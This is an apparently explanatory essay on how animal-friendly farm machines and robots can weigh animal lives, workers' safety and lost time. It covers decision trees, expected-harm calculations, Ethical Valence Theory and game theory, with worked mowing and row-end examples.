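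The mower's behavior also depends on the numbers in the tree. If the developer lowers the cut-off in question 4 from 50% to 25%, the mower stops for the same object instead of passing it slowly. The annotation would be true of both versions, so a reader who checked only the reasons would miss the most important moral choice in the tree. Bendel asks what happens when measurements are uncertain and suggests trying Bayesian networks, which use probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

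### LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG

*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. The robot follows a decision tree that checks whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal and how big it is. It can carry on if the animal is too big to fit into the nozzle, as a cat is. The robot uses a colour sensor and software that recognises the spots and then the whole insect, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted.

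Some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, so the design makes an exception that lets them do so. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a press text from the academic publisher De Gruyter, describes an owner who presets the robot to spare ladybirds but suck up unwanted species. Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach.

The prototype that three people at his school built in 2017 was much simpler. According to Bendel's *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (2022), they had too little time and experience to install anything except the colour sensor. The robot recognised an "abstracted" ladybird, presumably a simplified model, stopped in front of it and played a woman's cry as an alarm. A colour sensor could hardly tell a spider from a woodlouse, so the owner's choice of species seems to have been part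 of the design but not of the prototype.

HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a robotic lawnmower, is closer to a farm machine. Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026) dates the project from June 2019 to January 2020. A four-person team built the mower, this time without an annotated decision tree. When its thermal camera detects a warm object, the mower pauses, points a second camera at the object and runs image recognition, with a lamp to help at night. The team trained the software on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs. If it recognises one, the mower stops work for a longer period.

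Bendel's 2022 review reports that the mower detected hedgehogs "with ease" in a laboratory setting, but gives no detection rate and no count of false stops. It says that hedgehogs facing the other way, tall dense grass and dirty lenses might cause difficulty in practice. The grass and dirty lenses, at least, are routine in a hayfield. The two projects show that a small team can build a machine that acts on a moral rule, but a lab demonstration can't show how often the rule would save an animal outdoors.

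A rule against mowing at night may be a cheaper solution to the hedgehog problem. Robophilosophy describes commercial robotic mowers killing young hedgehogs in the dark, so the rule might save many of them without requiring a camera.

### How many animals farm machines kill

Bendel concedes that ladybirds on living-room floors are not a pressing problem, but animals in meadows are. The best figures broken down by species are old. *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* quotes German estimates based on a survey of the 1976/77 hunting year. These are minimum figures for farming operations in general.

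| Animal | Estimated deaths | Deaths as a share of the annual hunting bag |
|---|---|---|
| Roe deer fawns | 84,000 | 14.5% |
| Brown hares | 153,000 | 13.4% |
| Wild rabbits | 11,000 | 1.1% |
| Pheasants | 249,000 | 22.9% |
| Grey partridges | 69,000 | 21.9% |

These add up to 566,000 animals. Fawns make up only about 15% of them and the two birds more than half. The proportions may have changed since the 1970s, but a mower with a perfect rule about fawns could still leave most of the animals unprotected.

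Later authors disagree about what the fawn figure means. Cukor and colleagues apply it to West Germany, while *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer* applies it to Westphalia and treats the 14.5% as a mortality rate. West Germany seems more likely. If 84,000 is 14.5% of the hunting bag, hunters shot about 580,000 roe deer that year. The repellent study puts the recent annual bag for the whole Czech Republic at 100,000 to 125,000, so 580,000 is implausibly high for one German region.

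The same study concludes that mowing now kills hundreds of thousands of fawns a year in Central Europe. This is an extrapolation from the old figure, based on machines having become faster and wider, not a count. The study also cites research that attributed 31% of newborn fawn deaths in south-central Sweden to farm machinery, and 19.5% of 930 reported fawn deaths in Switzerland to mowing.

The risk to leverets (young hares) varies widely by crop. *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* cites estimated losses of 17–44% in forage and grass fields but only 2–4% in spring barley and winter wheat. A rule about leverets could therefore save many animals in one field and almost none in another. However, a Danish study found no relationship between grassland and the proportion of young hares.

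### What thermal cameras can detect

*Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* reports a fairly easy test of a tractor-mounted camera. On one day in June 2011, a tractor drove towards a caged rabbit and a caged chicken, which stood in for a leveret and a partridge. In ordinary grass, at speeds of up to 15 km/h, the software detected the animal in 83 of the 86 frames that contained one and raised one false alarm. A rule about nests has to deal with birds sitting in dense cover, but when the chicken was in dense grass, the software detected it in only 4 of 15 frames, when the camera was already very close.

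Higher speed didn't reduce the detection rate, but it left less margin for error. The software counted an animal only if it appeared in three consecutive frames, and at 15 km/h the rabbit was in view for just five. The camera covered a strip 2.1 metres wide about 5 metres away. A 14-metre mower would need seven such cameras, and at 15 km/h it would travel 5 metres in 1.2 seconds.

Drones have done better with fawns. Cukor and colleagues made 13 flights over Czech alfalfa fields between 2016 and 2018 and found 24 fawns, which gamekeepers carried to safety. They walked the fields after the harvest and found no dead fawns. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the same arithmetic as for the child dummy, a method that found 24 out of 24 fawns could still miss up to about one in eight, and someone walking a mown field could overlook a carcass.

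The flights took an average of 1.76 minutes per hectare, or about 34 hectares an hour without battery changes, faster than a 14-metre mower cuts. But the flights worked only from about 5 to 7 in the morning, in suitable weather, and Cukor and colleagues warn that a tired operator may miss an animal. An operator may also misidentify warm objects. *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer* reports that some targets first identified as animals in a drone survey turned out to be waste or other species.

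Cameras on mowers are not widely used, and Cukor and colleagues suspect this is because farmers lose time stopping to move animals. If so, a strict rule could save fewer animals than a lenient one that farmers are willing to leave switched on.

### Rules that don't depend on recognising an animal

Some rules can be applied before the machine meets an animal. Farmers can mow from the centre of a field outwards, so that animals have somewhere to flee, or leave strips uncut at the edge. They can also put black plastic sacks on poles the day before mowing. In an earlier study that Cukor and colleagues describe, 22 fawns were lying near such sacks. Their mothers moved 18 of them the same day and three more the next. A driverless mower could easily follow the rule about mowing direction, and could refuse to start until someone confirmed that the sacks were up.

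Rules of this kind still need evidence that they work. *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer* reports a test of a scent product on 20 plots, with five untreated plots for comparison. The median number of adult deer rose from 5.7 to 8.3 per 10 hectares after treatment, probably because females were moving into the meadows to give birth, and the number of fawns didn't fall. The rule "Apply repellent three weeks before mowing" is clear and easy to inspect, but on this evidence it doesn't work.

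Rules about where to search have a similar problem. Cukor and colleagues suggest concentrating on field edges, because about 60% of fawns in grassland lie within 50 metres of one. But their fields averaged 10 hectares, and 53% of a square field that size is within 50 metres of the edge, so the 60% may reflect field size more than any preference fawns have for edges. *Spatial scaling in bed‐site selection by roe deer fawns* instead recommends focusing on dense vegetation, probably far from woodland or roads. A programmer who read only one of these papers would send the drone to the wrong part of some fields.

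### Passive, active and proactive machines

Bendel's 2022 review sorts machines by what they do about animals. A passive machine observes, like a drone that reports a fawn to a driver. An active machine responds by itself, usually by changing its own dangerous behaviour, as HAPPY HEDGEHOG does. A proactive machine helps the animal, for example by picking up a fawn and carrying it out of the field. Bendel considers this not yet technically feasible, mainly because robots lack the mechanical skill. The boundaries aren't sharp. If the drone sends its stop command directly to a driverless harvester, a passive system becomes an active one.

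The more a machine does, the more rules it needs. The drone needs only a rule about what to report, whereas the mower also needs one about when to stop. A rescue robot would also need rules about where to put the fawn and what to do if the fawn is injured. Bendel suggests that people in a control centre could decide whether to kill an injured animal, if there aren't too many cases. Rescue would also change the value of stopping. In the mowing case, a stop takes 5 minutes partly because somebody has to deal with whatever is there.

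In August 2026, at the Robophilosophy conference in Dublin, Bendel proposed making animal-machine interaction a separate discipline, covering the design and governance of technologies that operate in relation to animals. According to the abstract that Robophilosophy quotes, machine ethics has an important role in developing animal-friendly systems. The 2022 review had already described animal-machine interaction as a recent research field. A separate discipline could be useful if it brought biologists and engineers together to measure how many animals a rule saves in real fields, which the prototype projects didn't do.

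### Problems with writing the rules in advance

The main attraction of a tree is that people can inspect it. A farmer can read the four questions above in a minute and object to the 50%. Programmers can turn the tree into code, and an auditor can compare the two, though formal checking would go further. Bendel (2018), in *Towards animal-friendly machines*, concedes that annotated trees are "not without problems and contradictions" but claims that they guarantee well-founded and secure actions. That claim is too strong, because a tree guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same action. On a mower the answers come from image recognition software, and an auditor can't learn from the tree how often that software is wrong.

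A decision tree also has to put every animal into some category. With 20 yes-or-no questions it has at most 21 endpoints, and questions about people, slopes and weather use up some of those. The animals at risk in a meadow include fawns, leverets, foxes, nesting partridges and endangered corncrakes. Many species can share an endpoint, but the developer still has to decide what the mower does when it meets an animal that nobody listed. If the default is to carry on, the mower may kill an animal just because the developer didn't know to list it. A mower with only a thermal camera couldn't apply a rule about frogs anyway, because a frog is about as warm as the grass around it.

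Rules can also conflict. Suppose a farmer wants the mower to spare hares but kill voles, which damage grassland. These rules conflict when the camera detects a small, warm animal that could be either a newborn leveret or a large vole. If the question about hares comes first, the mower stops for voles, and if the question about voles comes first, it kills leverets. The order of the questions therefore ranks interests, and annotations on individual questions may not record that ranking. Stopping resolves most conflicts between two animals that the farmer wants to spare, since it harms neither, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between an animal the farmer wants to spare and one the farmer wants dead.

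Even a branch that looks purely technical can contain a value judgement. Bendel's car tree exempts insects because braking for them would be uneconomical, which assumes that an insect's life is worth less than a brief delay. Most people would agree, but it is a moral assumption all the same. Bendel himself observes that many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and argues that ugly or rare animals deserve protection too. A tree can record either view, but it can't help anyone choose between them, and it doesn't say how much more a kitten counts. (That would take numerical weights.)

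Bendel replies that narrow machines in narrow settings need few rules. In the LADYBIRD paper, he rejects the claim that moral machines require a global ethics. He argues that in a house or garden, often only the residents' morality counts, and buyers can choose a robot by its label as they choose organic food. This is convincing for a robotic lawnmower, which moves slowly, meets few kinds of animal and can stop with almost no loss, but less convincing for a machine in a hayfield. Bendel calls lawns relatively complex environments and meadows even more complex, and people other than the farmer care what happens to wild hares and corncrakes.

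Part of the reply does apply here. The mower in the running example has only three actions, so it needs to tell two species apart only if they require different actions. A developer could drop the species list and have the mower make a slow pass for any warm object that might be an animal in hiding. That rule would cover leverets and nesting birds as well as fawns, provided the camera can detect them and a raised cutter clears them. The farmer would have to accept more slow passes and could no longer use the mower to kill voles.

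## How can a machine weigh competing interests by calculation?

A calculation requires the developer to put a number on how much delay a fawn's life is worth, which a decision tree leaves unstated. The simplest method is to minimise expected harm. For each action, the developer multiplies the probability of each outcome by its harm weight, sums the results and adds a penalty for the action itself, such as the delay it causes. The machine then takes the action with the lowest total.

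In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Noah Goodall applies much the same formula to a car on a bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash only if the bus swerves back. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest technical problem and the severity of each outcome the hardest moral one. The same is probably true for a mower, though its choices are less dramatic.

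### The mowing case with three actions

Here H is the harm weight of a fawn's death. The chance of a death is 0.3 if the mower carries on and 0.06 if it makes a slow pass.

| Action | Expected cost in minutes | If H = 2 | If H = 30 | If H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.3H | 0.6 | 9 | 30 |
| Slow pass | 1 + 0.06H | 1.12 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Carrying on and the slow pass have the same expected loss when 0.3H = 1 + 0.06H, which gives H = 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The slow pass and stopping have the same expected loss when 1 + 0.06H = 5, which gives H = 4/0.06, or about 66.7. So the mower should carry on if a fawn's life is worth less than 4.2 minutes of work, make a slow pass if it is worth between 4.2 and 66.7 minutes, and stop if it is worth more. Two developers with the same camera and the same probability could build mowers that behave differently, without either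 making an arithmetic mistake, if they chose different values for H.

When the only two options were carrying on and stopping, stopping became the better choice at about 17 minutes. With H at 30, stopping is better than carrying on, but the slow pass is better than both, so leaving out an option can change the answer.

For other probabilities, the choice depends only on p × H. The mower carries on when this product is below 1.25 minutes, makes a slow pass when it is between 1.25 and 20, and stops when it is above 20. A developer can use these figures to check a set of written rules. The decision tree for the mowing case switched from carrying on to a slow pass at a 5% chance of a fawn, and from a slow pass to stopping at 50%. The 5% cut-off is right if a fawn is worth 25 minutes (1.25/0.05), and the 50% cut-off is right if it is worth 40 (20/0.5), so the tree implies two different values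 for the same fawn.

Minutes are an awkward unit because their value changes. If rain is due in the evening, a lost minute of mowing may cost the farmer three times as much as usual. A farmer who had fixed a fawn's value in money, at the equivalent of 90 ordinary minutes, would then have to lower H from 90 to 30. The mower would stop for possible fawns in settled weather but only slow down for them before rain. Fixing H in minutes avoids this, but protecting each fawn then costs the farmer more when time is short.

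### Value-of-life models

A value-of-life model gives every kind of being or object a single number. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) tested whether such a scale can describe people's choices. They put 105 participants in a virtual car heading for two obstacles, one in each lane, and asked them to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to respond in some trials and one second in others.

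When people had four seconds to choose, a model with one number per obstacle predicted 91.6% of their choices. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs predicted 89.3%, because 909 trials were too few to estimate so many numbers. A third model had only five categories, with all single animals in one of them, and still predicted 91.2%. On this evidence, a single scale can describe such choices well, and giving each species its own value barely improves the predictions.

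These numbers can't serve as harm weights, though, because expected harm depends on the ratios between weights, and the model uses only the difference between the two obstacles' values. Adding 10 to every value would change the ratios but leave every prediction the same. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives a 65.5% chance that a participant would spare the boy, but doesn't mean that the boy counts 1.3 times as much. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it must either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. To minimize expected harm, it should hit the dog if the injury is more than 20 times as bad as the dog's death. The experiment can't show whether people think it is, because every collision in it was certain. The headsets contribute little to this gap, since *How does the method change what we measure?* found that people make largely the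 same choices from text descriptions.

### Ethical Valence Theory

Ethical Valence Theory, a method for automated vehicles, treats each affected party as holding a claim on the vehicle, ranks the claims and weighs them against expected harm. *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (Evans, 2021) presents it as an alternative to strictly programming a traditional moral theory and to extracting principles from large datasets of moral preferences. The fullest account is in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020).

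Everyone in or near the vehicle has a claim not to be harmed. The worse the likely injury, the stronger the claim. A pedestrian who might lose a leg therefore has a stronger claim than a passenger who might get a bruise.

Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how far the public would accept putting that person's claim first. Evans and colleagues give an example based on age and type of road user. Pedestrians aged 18 or under come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. Between two groups, the one with more highly ranked members takes precedence.

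To estimate harm, the procedure multiplies the change in a person's speed during the collision by a vulnerability factor, 1/(1 − P), where P is the probability of serious injury in that kind of collision. A collision counts as severe above a speed difference of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 metres per second for a frontal collision between vehicles. To allow for imperfect steering, the model assumes that the car carries out the chosen manoeuvre with probability 0.8 and each neighbouring one with probability 0.1, then averages over these outcomes to get the expected harm. It also assumes that the car has exact positions for everyone.

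A moral profile then determines whom the car protects. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the risk to its own passengers isn't severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers as long as the risk to anyone ranked above them isn't severe.

The procedure applies only in a dilemma, when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. For risk-averse altruism it goes as follows:

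1. Calculate the expected harm to each party for each action.
2. Discard the actions whose collisions are severe.
3. From the rest, choose the action with the least expected harm to the highest-ranked road user, and break ties by choosing the least harm to the passengers.
4. If step 2 leaves nothing, choose the action with the least expected harm to the passengers.

Evans and colleagues ran this on a simulated street where the car can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the other car second and the self-driving car third. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the expected harms are:

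| Action | To the self-driving car | To the other car | To the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

Every collision is severe at this speed. The altruist car therefore falls back on protecting its passengers and hits the pedestrian, while the egoist car hits the wall. At 7.5 metres per second, collisions with the pedestrian and the wall are no longer severe, and the altruist car hits the wall while the egoist car hits the pedestrian.

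The names of the profiles therefore don't reliably indicate what the car does at a given speed. The two scenes show that the procedure runs and that its settings matter. They don't test whether the public would accept any of the four outcomes, which is what valences are for. The published figures also seem to contain a small error. The stated rule gives the two outermost manoeuvres a 0.9 chance of success, but the calculation of the self-driving car's own harm appears to use 0.8. Correcting this wouldn't change any of the choices.

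### Ranking claims and adding up harms

In its original form, Ethical Valence Theory doesn't add different people's claims together. Evans and colleagues take this restriction from contractualism, a moral theory in which objections to a principle must come from single individuals. Many small losses therefore can't outweigh one large loss, whereas they can in an expected-harm calculation, which adds them up.

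In the table, the expected harms add up to 14.2 for hitting the wall, 16.7 for hitting the pedestrian and 23.7 for hitting the other car, so the self-driving car should hit the wall. But it has three occupants and the other car has two. If each car's harm counts once per occupant, the totals become 39.5 for the wall, 23.3 for the pedestrian and 52.9 for the other car, so the self-driving car should hit the pedestrian instead. Under either profile, the number of occupants matters only if it changes a car's rank.

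Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, relax the restriction by turning valences into numerical weights. In ordinary driving, a higher weight makes the car slow down or keep further away from someone. For dilemmas they offer three rules:

- The contractarian rule minimises the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must also obey the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in the situation.
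- The utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, where w is a person's weight and h is that person's expected harm.
- The egalitarian rule also multiplies each term by the variance of that person's harm, to discourage very unequal outcomes.

The utilitarian version is an expected-harm calculation, since w × h serves the same function as probability times harm weight. The chapter contains no simulation results for these rules. It doesn't specify how to set the weights, but suggests starting from standard cases with agreed answers.

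*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines several principles in one cost function. The planner is designed to reduce the average risk, the differences in risk between road users and the greatest possible harm to any of them. It discounts the risk to people who caused the danger, though never to zero. It also sets a maximum acceptable risk and exceeds it only when no other path is available.

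Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights, leaving out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did and considerably lowered the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. However, in the accidents that happened in the simulation, other road users suffered similar total harm under both planners. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

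### Claims on a farm

Evans and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated cars, and nobody appears to have published an application to a farm machine. The closest work involving animals is *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, about drones that drive birds away from runways. Its approach weighs human, animal and legal factors together, but the paper lists defining the scoring functions as an open challenge. The discussion below therefore adapts the theory from road vehicles to farm machines, using illustrative numbers.

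Suppose the claimants are a worker, a fawn, the crop and the owner. The harm formula fails here because it ignores the mower's blades, which cause most of the injury. A mower at 15 km/h moves at 4.2 metres per second, below the formula's limit of 6.94, so running into a worker would count as not severe. A farm version would have to estimate the chance of death or serious injury directly.

The crop also has no claim of its own, because the theory counts only harm to humans and gives no weight to a tree or a monument. A developer could extend the theory to the fawn, which has a welfare of its own, but a barley plant presumably has none. Damage to the crop would then count as part of the owner's loss.

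*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that existing motion planners ignore other road users' perspectives on risk, and proposes a planner that can switch between perspectives. A driverless mower has no passengers, so the machine's perspective is really the owner's. The owner stands to lose time and money rather than life, which makes threshold egoism much harder to defend.

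Suppose the worker ranks first, the fawn second and the owner third. In the mowing case no worker is present, so the fawn ranks highest. An altruist mower stops if it may delay the owner by up to 10 minutes per encounter, but makes a slow pass if the limit is 3 minutes. An egoist mower makes a slow pass if it treats risks to the fawn as severe above 10%, and stops if that limit is 5%. These limits determine what the mower does, as H did before, so the procedure still needs numbers even when the claims are ranked.

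A harder case is the wet slope, where the mower can't stop and can only choose where to slide.

| Direction | Chance of seriously injuring the worker | Chance of killing the fawn | Owner's loss, including crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2% | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Straight on | 0 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| Right, into a standing crop | 0 | 0 | 240 minutes |

Both methods rule out turning left. Under the altruist procedure, the other two directions then tie because the worker is equally safe in both. The procedure breaks ties in favour of the passengers, and the owner takes their place here, so the mower goes straight on and probably kills the fawn. As written, the procedure protects only the highest-ranked claimant, so a fawn ranked second is not protected. A farm version would have to consider each claimant in order of rank. It would then send the mower into the crop, however valuable, unless someone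 set a limit on the owner's loss.

The expected harm is 5 + 0.9H minutes if the mower goes straight on, where H is the value of a fawn in minutes, and 240 minutes if it goes right and flattens the crop. To minimize expected harm, the mower should go right if H is more than about 261.

### Who decides the ranking?

A valence records what the public will accept, which may be unjust. Evans and colleagues ask how to ensure that the data behind valences are fair, and what to do if the data threaten human rights. Their own example ranks people by age, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids.

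In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues reply that valences shouldn't measure popularity. Valences are meant to bring in factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, which a calculation of physical harm may miss. This is a sensible aim, but the theory doesn't enforce it, since the people who set up the machine choose the criteria. Evans and colleagues' own hypothetical example is a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. It discriminates even though it has no opinion about either group. A tractor that kept further away from the owner's family than from seasonal workers would also discriminate.

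Farm developers can avoid most of this problem by giving every person the same top rank. They give up little by doing so, because a farm machine rarely has to choose between people. They should also be careful with characteristics that affect how badly a person would be hurt. Goodall observes that a car which minimises harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without. A harvester that passed closer to workers in protective clothing would similarly penalise them for being careful.

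Equal rank isn't realistic for animals, because almost nobody wants a mower to treat a slug like a fawn. The evidence about how people rank animals is also weak. In the slow trials run by Sütfeld and colleagues, the model with separate numbers for each pair put a goat above a boar, the boar above a deer, and the deer above the goat. This circle may well be due to chance rather than the lack of a consistent ranking, since 909 trials over 153 pairs is only about six per pair. Because a single category for all animals predicted choices almost as well, a developer could reasonably start with the same weight for every mammal and bird a mower might meet. This would at least stop partridges from losing out because they are less appealing than fawns.

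*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* quotes a definition on which something has moral status only if it has interests and moral agents have obligations based on them. On that view, soil has no moral status, though earthworms might. The calculation can still count the soil's effects on the owner's future harvests and on people downstream who receive the run-off. A developer who doubts that anyone can put a value on these effects could instead set a limit, such as keeping heavy machines off the field when the ground is too wet.

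### Can a life and lost time share a scale?

Goodall calls it problematic to reduce death, injury and property damage to comparable numbers. A car that used insurance costs, for example, would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by leaving out property damage and declining to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. A mower's calculation can't leave out property, because the animal's life usually has to be weighed against lost time and damaged crops.

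There may be no fact about how many minutes of work a fawn is worth. Imagine a farmer who can't choose between saving a fawn and saving 30 minutes of work. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding one minute would settle the choice. If the farmer still can't choose at 31 minutes, then the fawn and the original 30 minutes aren't equal, and neither is better. Philosophers take cases like this as evidence that some goods can't be measured on a common scale.

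The mower still has to act, and any action it takes is consistent with some range of weights. A mower that makes a slow pass behaves as if a fawn were worth between 4.2 and 66.7 minutes. This doesn't prove that lives and minutes are comparable, but the mower makes the trade-off whether or not anyone names a number.

The ranges also make the disagreement smaller than it looks. If a panel's estimates run from 10 to 60 minutes, every member should favour the slow pass, so they don't need to agree on a figure. If the estimates run from 10 to 200, the calculation still rules out carrying on but doesn't settle whether to make the slow pass or stop, so the farmer could be free to pick either.

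### Very small risks of very large harms

The mowing case assumes that the sensors have ruled out a person, but in practice some chance always remains, and an expected-harm calculation should include it. This example uses the earlier illustrative harm weight of 1,000,000 minutes for a person and assumes that a slow pass also reduces this risk to a fifth. If the chance of a person is 1 in 10,000, carrying on adds 100 minutes of expected harm and a slow pass adds 20, so the mower should stop, whatever weight a fawn is given. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, carrying on adds 10 minutes and a slow pass adds 2, so the mower should at least slow down, even if a fawn is given no weight.

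So the fawn's fate depends on a probability that hardly anyone could measure. The developer can adjust H repeatedly without changing the mower's behaviour.

The usual remedy is to take the largest harm out of the sum, as the maximum acceptable risk does in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. They leave its value for society to decide and point out that a vehicle that accepted no risk could never move. On a farm, the mower would first apply the stop-and-ask rule to anything that might be a person, and only then weigh animals against working time. Some risk to people would remain, but it would no longer determine whether the mower slows down or stops for a fawn.

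Replacing the sum with a ranking wouldn't solve the problem. If the worker always comes first, a one-in-a-billion risk to the worker outweighs the certain death of a fawn. The severity limits in Ethical Valence Theory don't prevent this, because they depend on the collision's speed, not its likelihood. A farm version would also need to ignore risks below some probability.

### One pass and a whole season

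Expected harms can be added across encounters. Over the season, always stopping instead of making the slow pass takes 66.7 extra minutes per fawn saved. Stopping becomes worthwhile in a single encounter at the same figure, so someone who reasons consistently should give the same answer for one pass as for the season.

Calculation can also help a machine use limited time well. Suppose 20 of the 40 objects each have a 0.5 probability of being a fawn, the other 20 each have a 0.1 probability, and the farmer will accept two hours of delay. Stopping for the likelier group and making slow passes for the rest takes exactly 120 minutes and kills 0.4 fawns on average. Doing the reverse takes the same time but kills an average of 2. With any harm weight between 40 and 200 minutes, the machine will choose the first plan.

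Comparing individual claims one encounter at a time leaves out how the owner's losses add up over a season. Each fawn faces the mower once or twice, but the owner loses time at every stop. A 5-minute delay looks trivial beside a 30% risk of death, and it looks just as trivial at the fortieth stop, when the owner has already lost more than three hours. A developer could instead cap the time the owner loses in a season. But if the cap were two hours and the mower stopped at every encounter, it would use up that time after 24 encounters, and a fawn's protection would depend on how early in the season the mower reached it.

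Small risks to people add up across a fleet. Sütfeld and colleagues note that situations that are very unlikely for one car become very likely across all the cars that run the same software. A one-in-a-million risk of injury seems negligible for a single pass, but if 1,000 mowers each make 10,000 such passes in a season, they will injure ten people on average. A manufacturer therefore needs to multiply the risk per pass by the number of passes across the fleet before deciding whether it is acceptable.

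## What does game theory add when several parties react to one another?

In the mowing calculations, the warm object is a fawn with probability 0.3 no matter how the developer sets the mower. But workers who share a field with a robot notice how it behaves and change their own behavior in response.

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which several parties react to one another. A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and numerical payoffs, which measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player is making a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own action alone.

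### A worker and a robot at a row end

Suppose a fruit picker and a harvesting robot reach the end of a row together, and only one can pass at a time. Whoever waits loses 1 unit, which could be ten seconds, whether or not the other also waits. If neither waits, they collide and each loses 100. The robot's payoffs are its owner's. The picker's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Robot goes ahead | Robot gives way |
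|---|---|---|
| Worker goes ahead | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| Worker gives way | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the robot goes ahead, the worker's best reply is to give way and lose 1 instead of 100. If the robot gives way, the worker's best reply is to go ahead. The same holds for the robot, so there are two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither party chooses at random. The worker gives way in one, and the robot gives way in the other.

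The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The worker is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected loss. If the robot goes ahead with probability q, the worker loses 100q units on average by going ahead and 1 unit by giving way, so q must be 0.01. By the same reasoning, the worker also goes ahead with probability 0.01. They collide once in 10,000 meetings and both wait in 98% of them. Each loses 1 unit on average, as much as someone who always gives way. If they took turns, each would lose only half a unit on average and they would never collide.

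The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) describes a similar game between a vehicle and a pedestrian. That game always has an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits, and under some payoffs it has another in which both choose at random. A robot built to expect workers to wait could hit workers who are used to robots waiting. A developer therefore has to find out what people in the field expect, or give them a clear rule about who goes first.

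### A robot that always gives way

The developer fixes the robot's behaviour before it reaches the field, and the workers then respond to that behaviour. Game theorists call a choice that is fixed in advance and known to the others a commitment. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective* (Yoo, 2023) describes a model by Di and colleagues in which a car manufacturer commits to how careful its cars will be, and human drivers then decide how careful to be themselves. The drivers may take less care if the cars make the road safer.

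Suppose the developer commits the robot to always giving way. The worker's best reply is to go ahead, so workers who understand the robot will always cross in front of it. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, raised this problem for roads, where pedestrians and human drivers might dominate cars that always avoid accidents. Such a car might hardly move in a crowd.

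In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a remedy called Sequential Chicken. The model divides both paths into boxes. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian each move slowly (one box) or fast (two boxes), and both incur a penalty if they reach the crossing point together. The software works backwards from that point to find the equilibrium at every position. The chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as the two approach each other, so there is always some chance that the vehicle will keep going. This threat gives pedestrians a reason to let it pass.

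In the experiment, 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. They had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them down too, and a passenger in the vehicle could cut the power at any time. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But within about a metre nearly all yielded, whereas the model predicts that about half would.

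The penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds of lost time. Soni and Fox would have expected a penalty of millions of seconds for a real collision. They suggest that the penalty partly reflects discomfort at a close approach, and that people trusted the passenger to prevent an impact. Using the 3 seconds as a harm weight would be a mistake. A robot that did so in the row-end game would go ahead a third of the time if waiting took 1 second.

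The passenger made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The participants involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and wouldn't have been so aggressive without this safeguard. Three incidents are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that people behave more aggressively toward a machine they know will stop.

A farm probably doesn't need the threat that a robot might go ahead. If a robot gives way 60 times a day and loses ten seconds each time, it loses ten minutes a day. With the earlier illustrative harm weight of 1,000,000 minutes for a person, the robot in the mixed equilibrium would go ahead once in 6 million meetings, which no worker would notice. If it went ahead often enough for workers to notice, it would put people in danger to save ten seconds each time. So always giving way is the better commitment at a row end, even though workers will take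 advantage of it.

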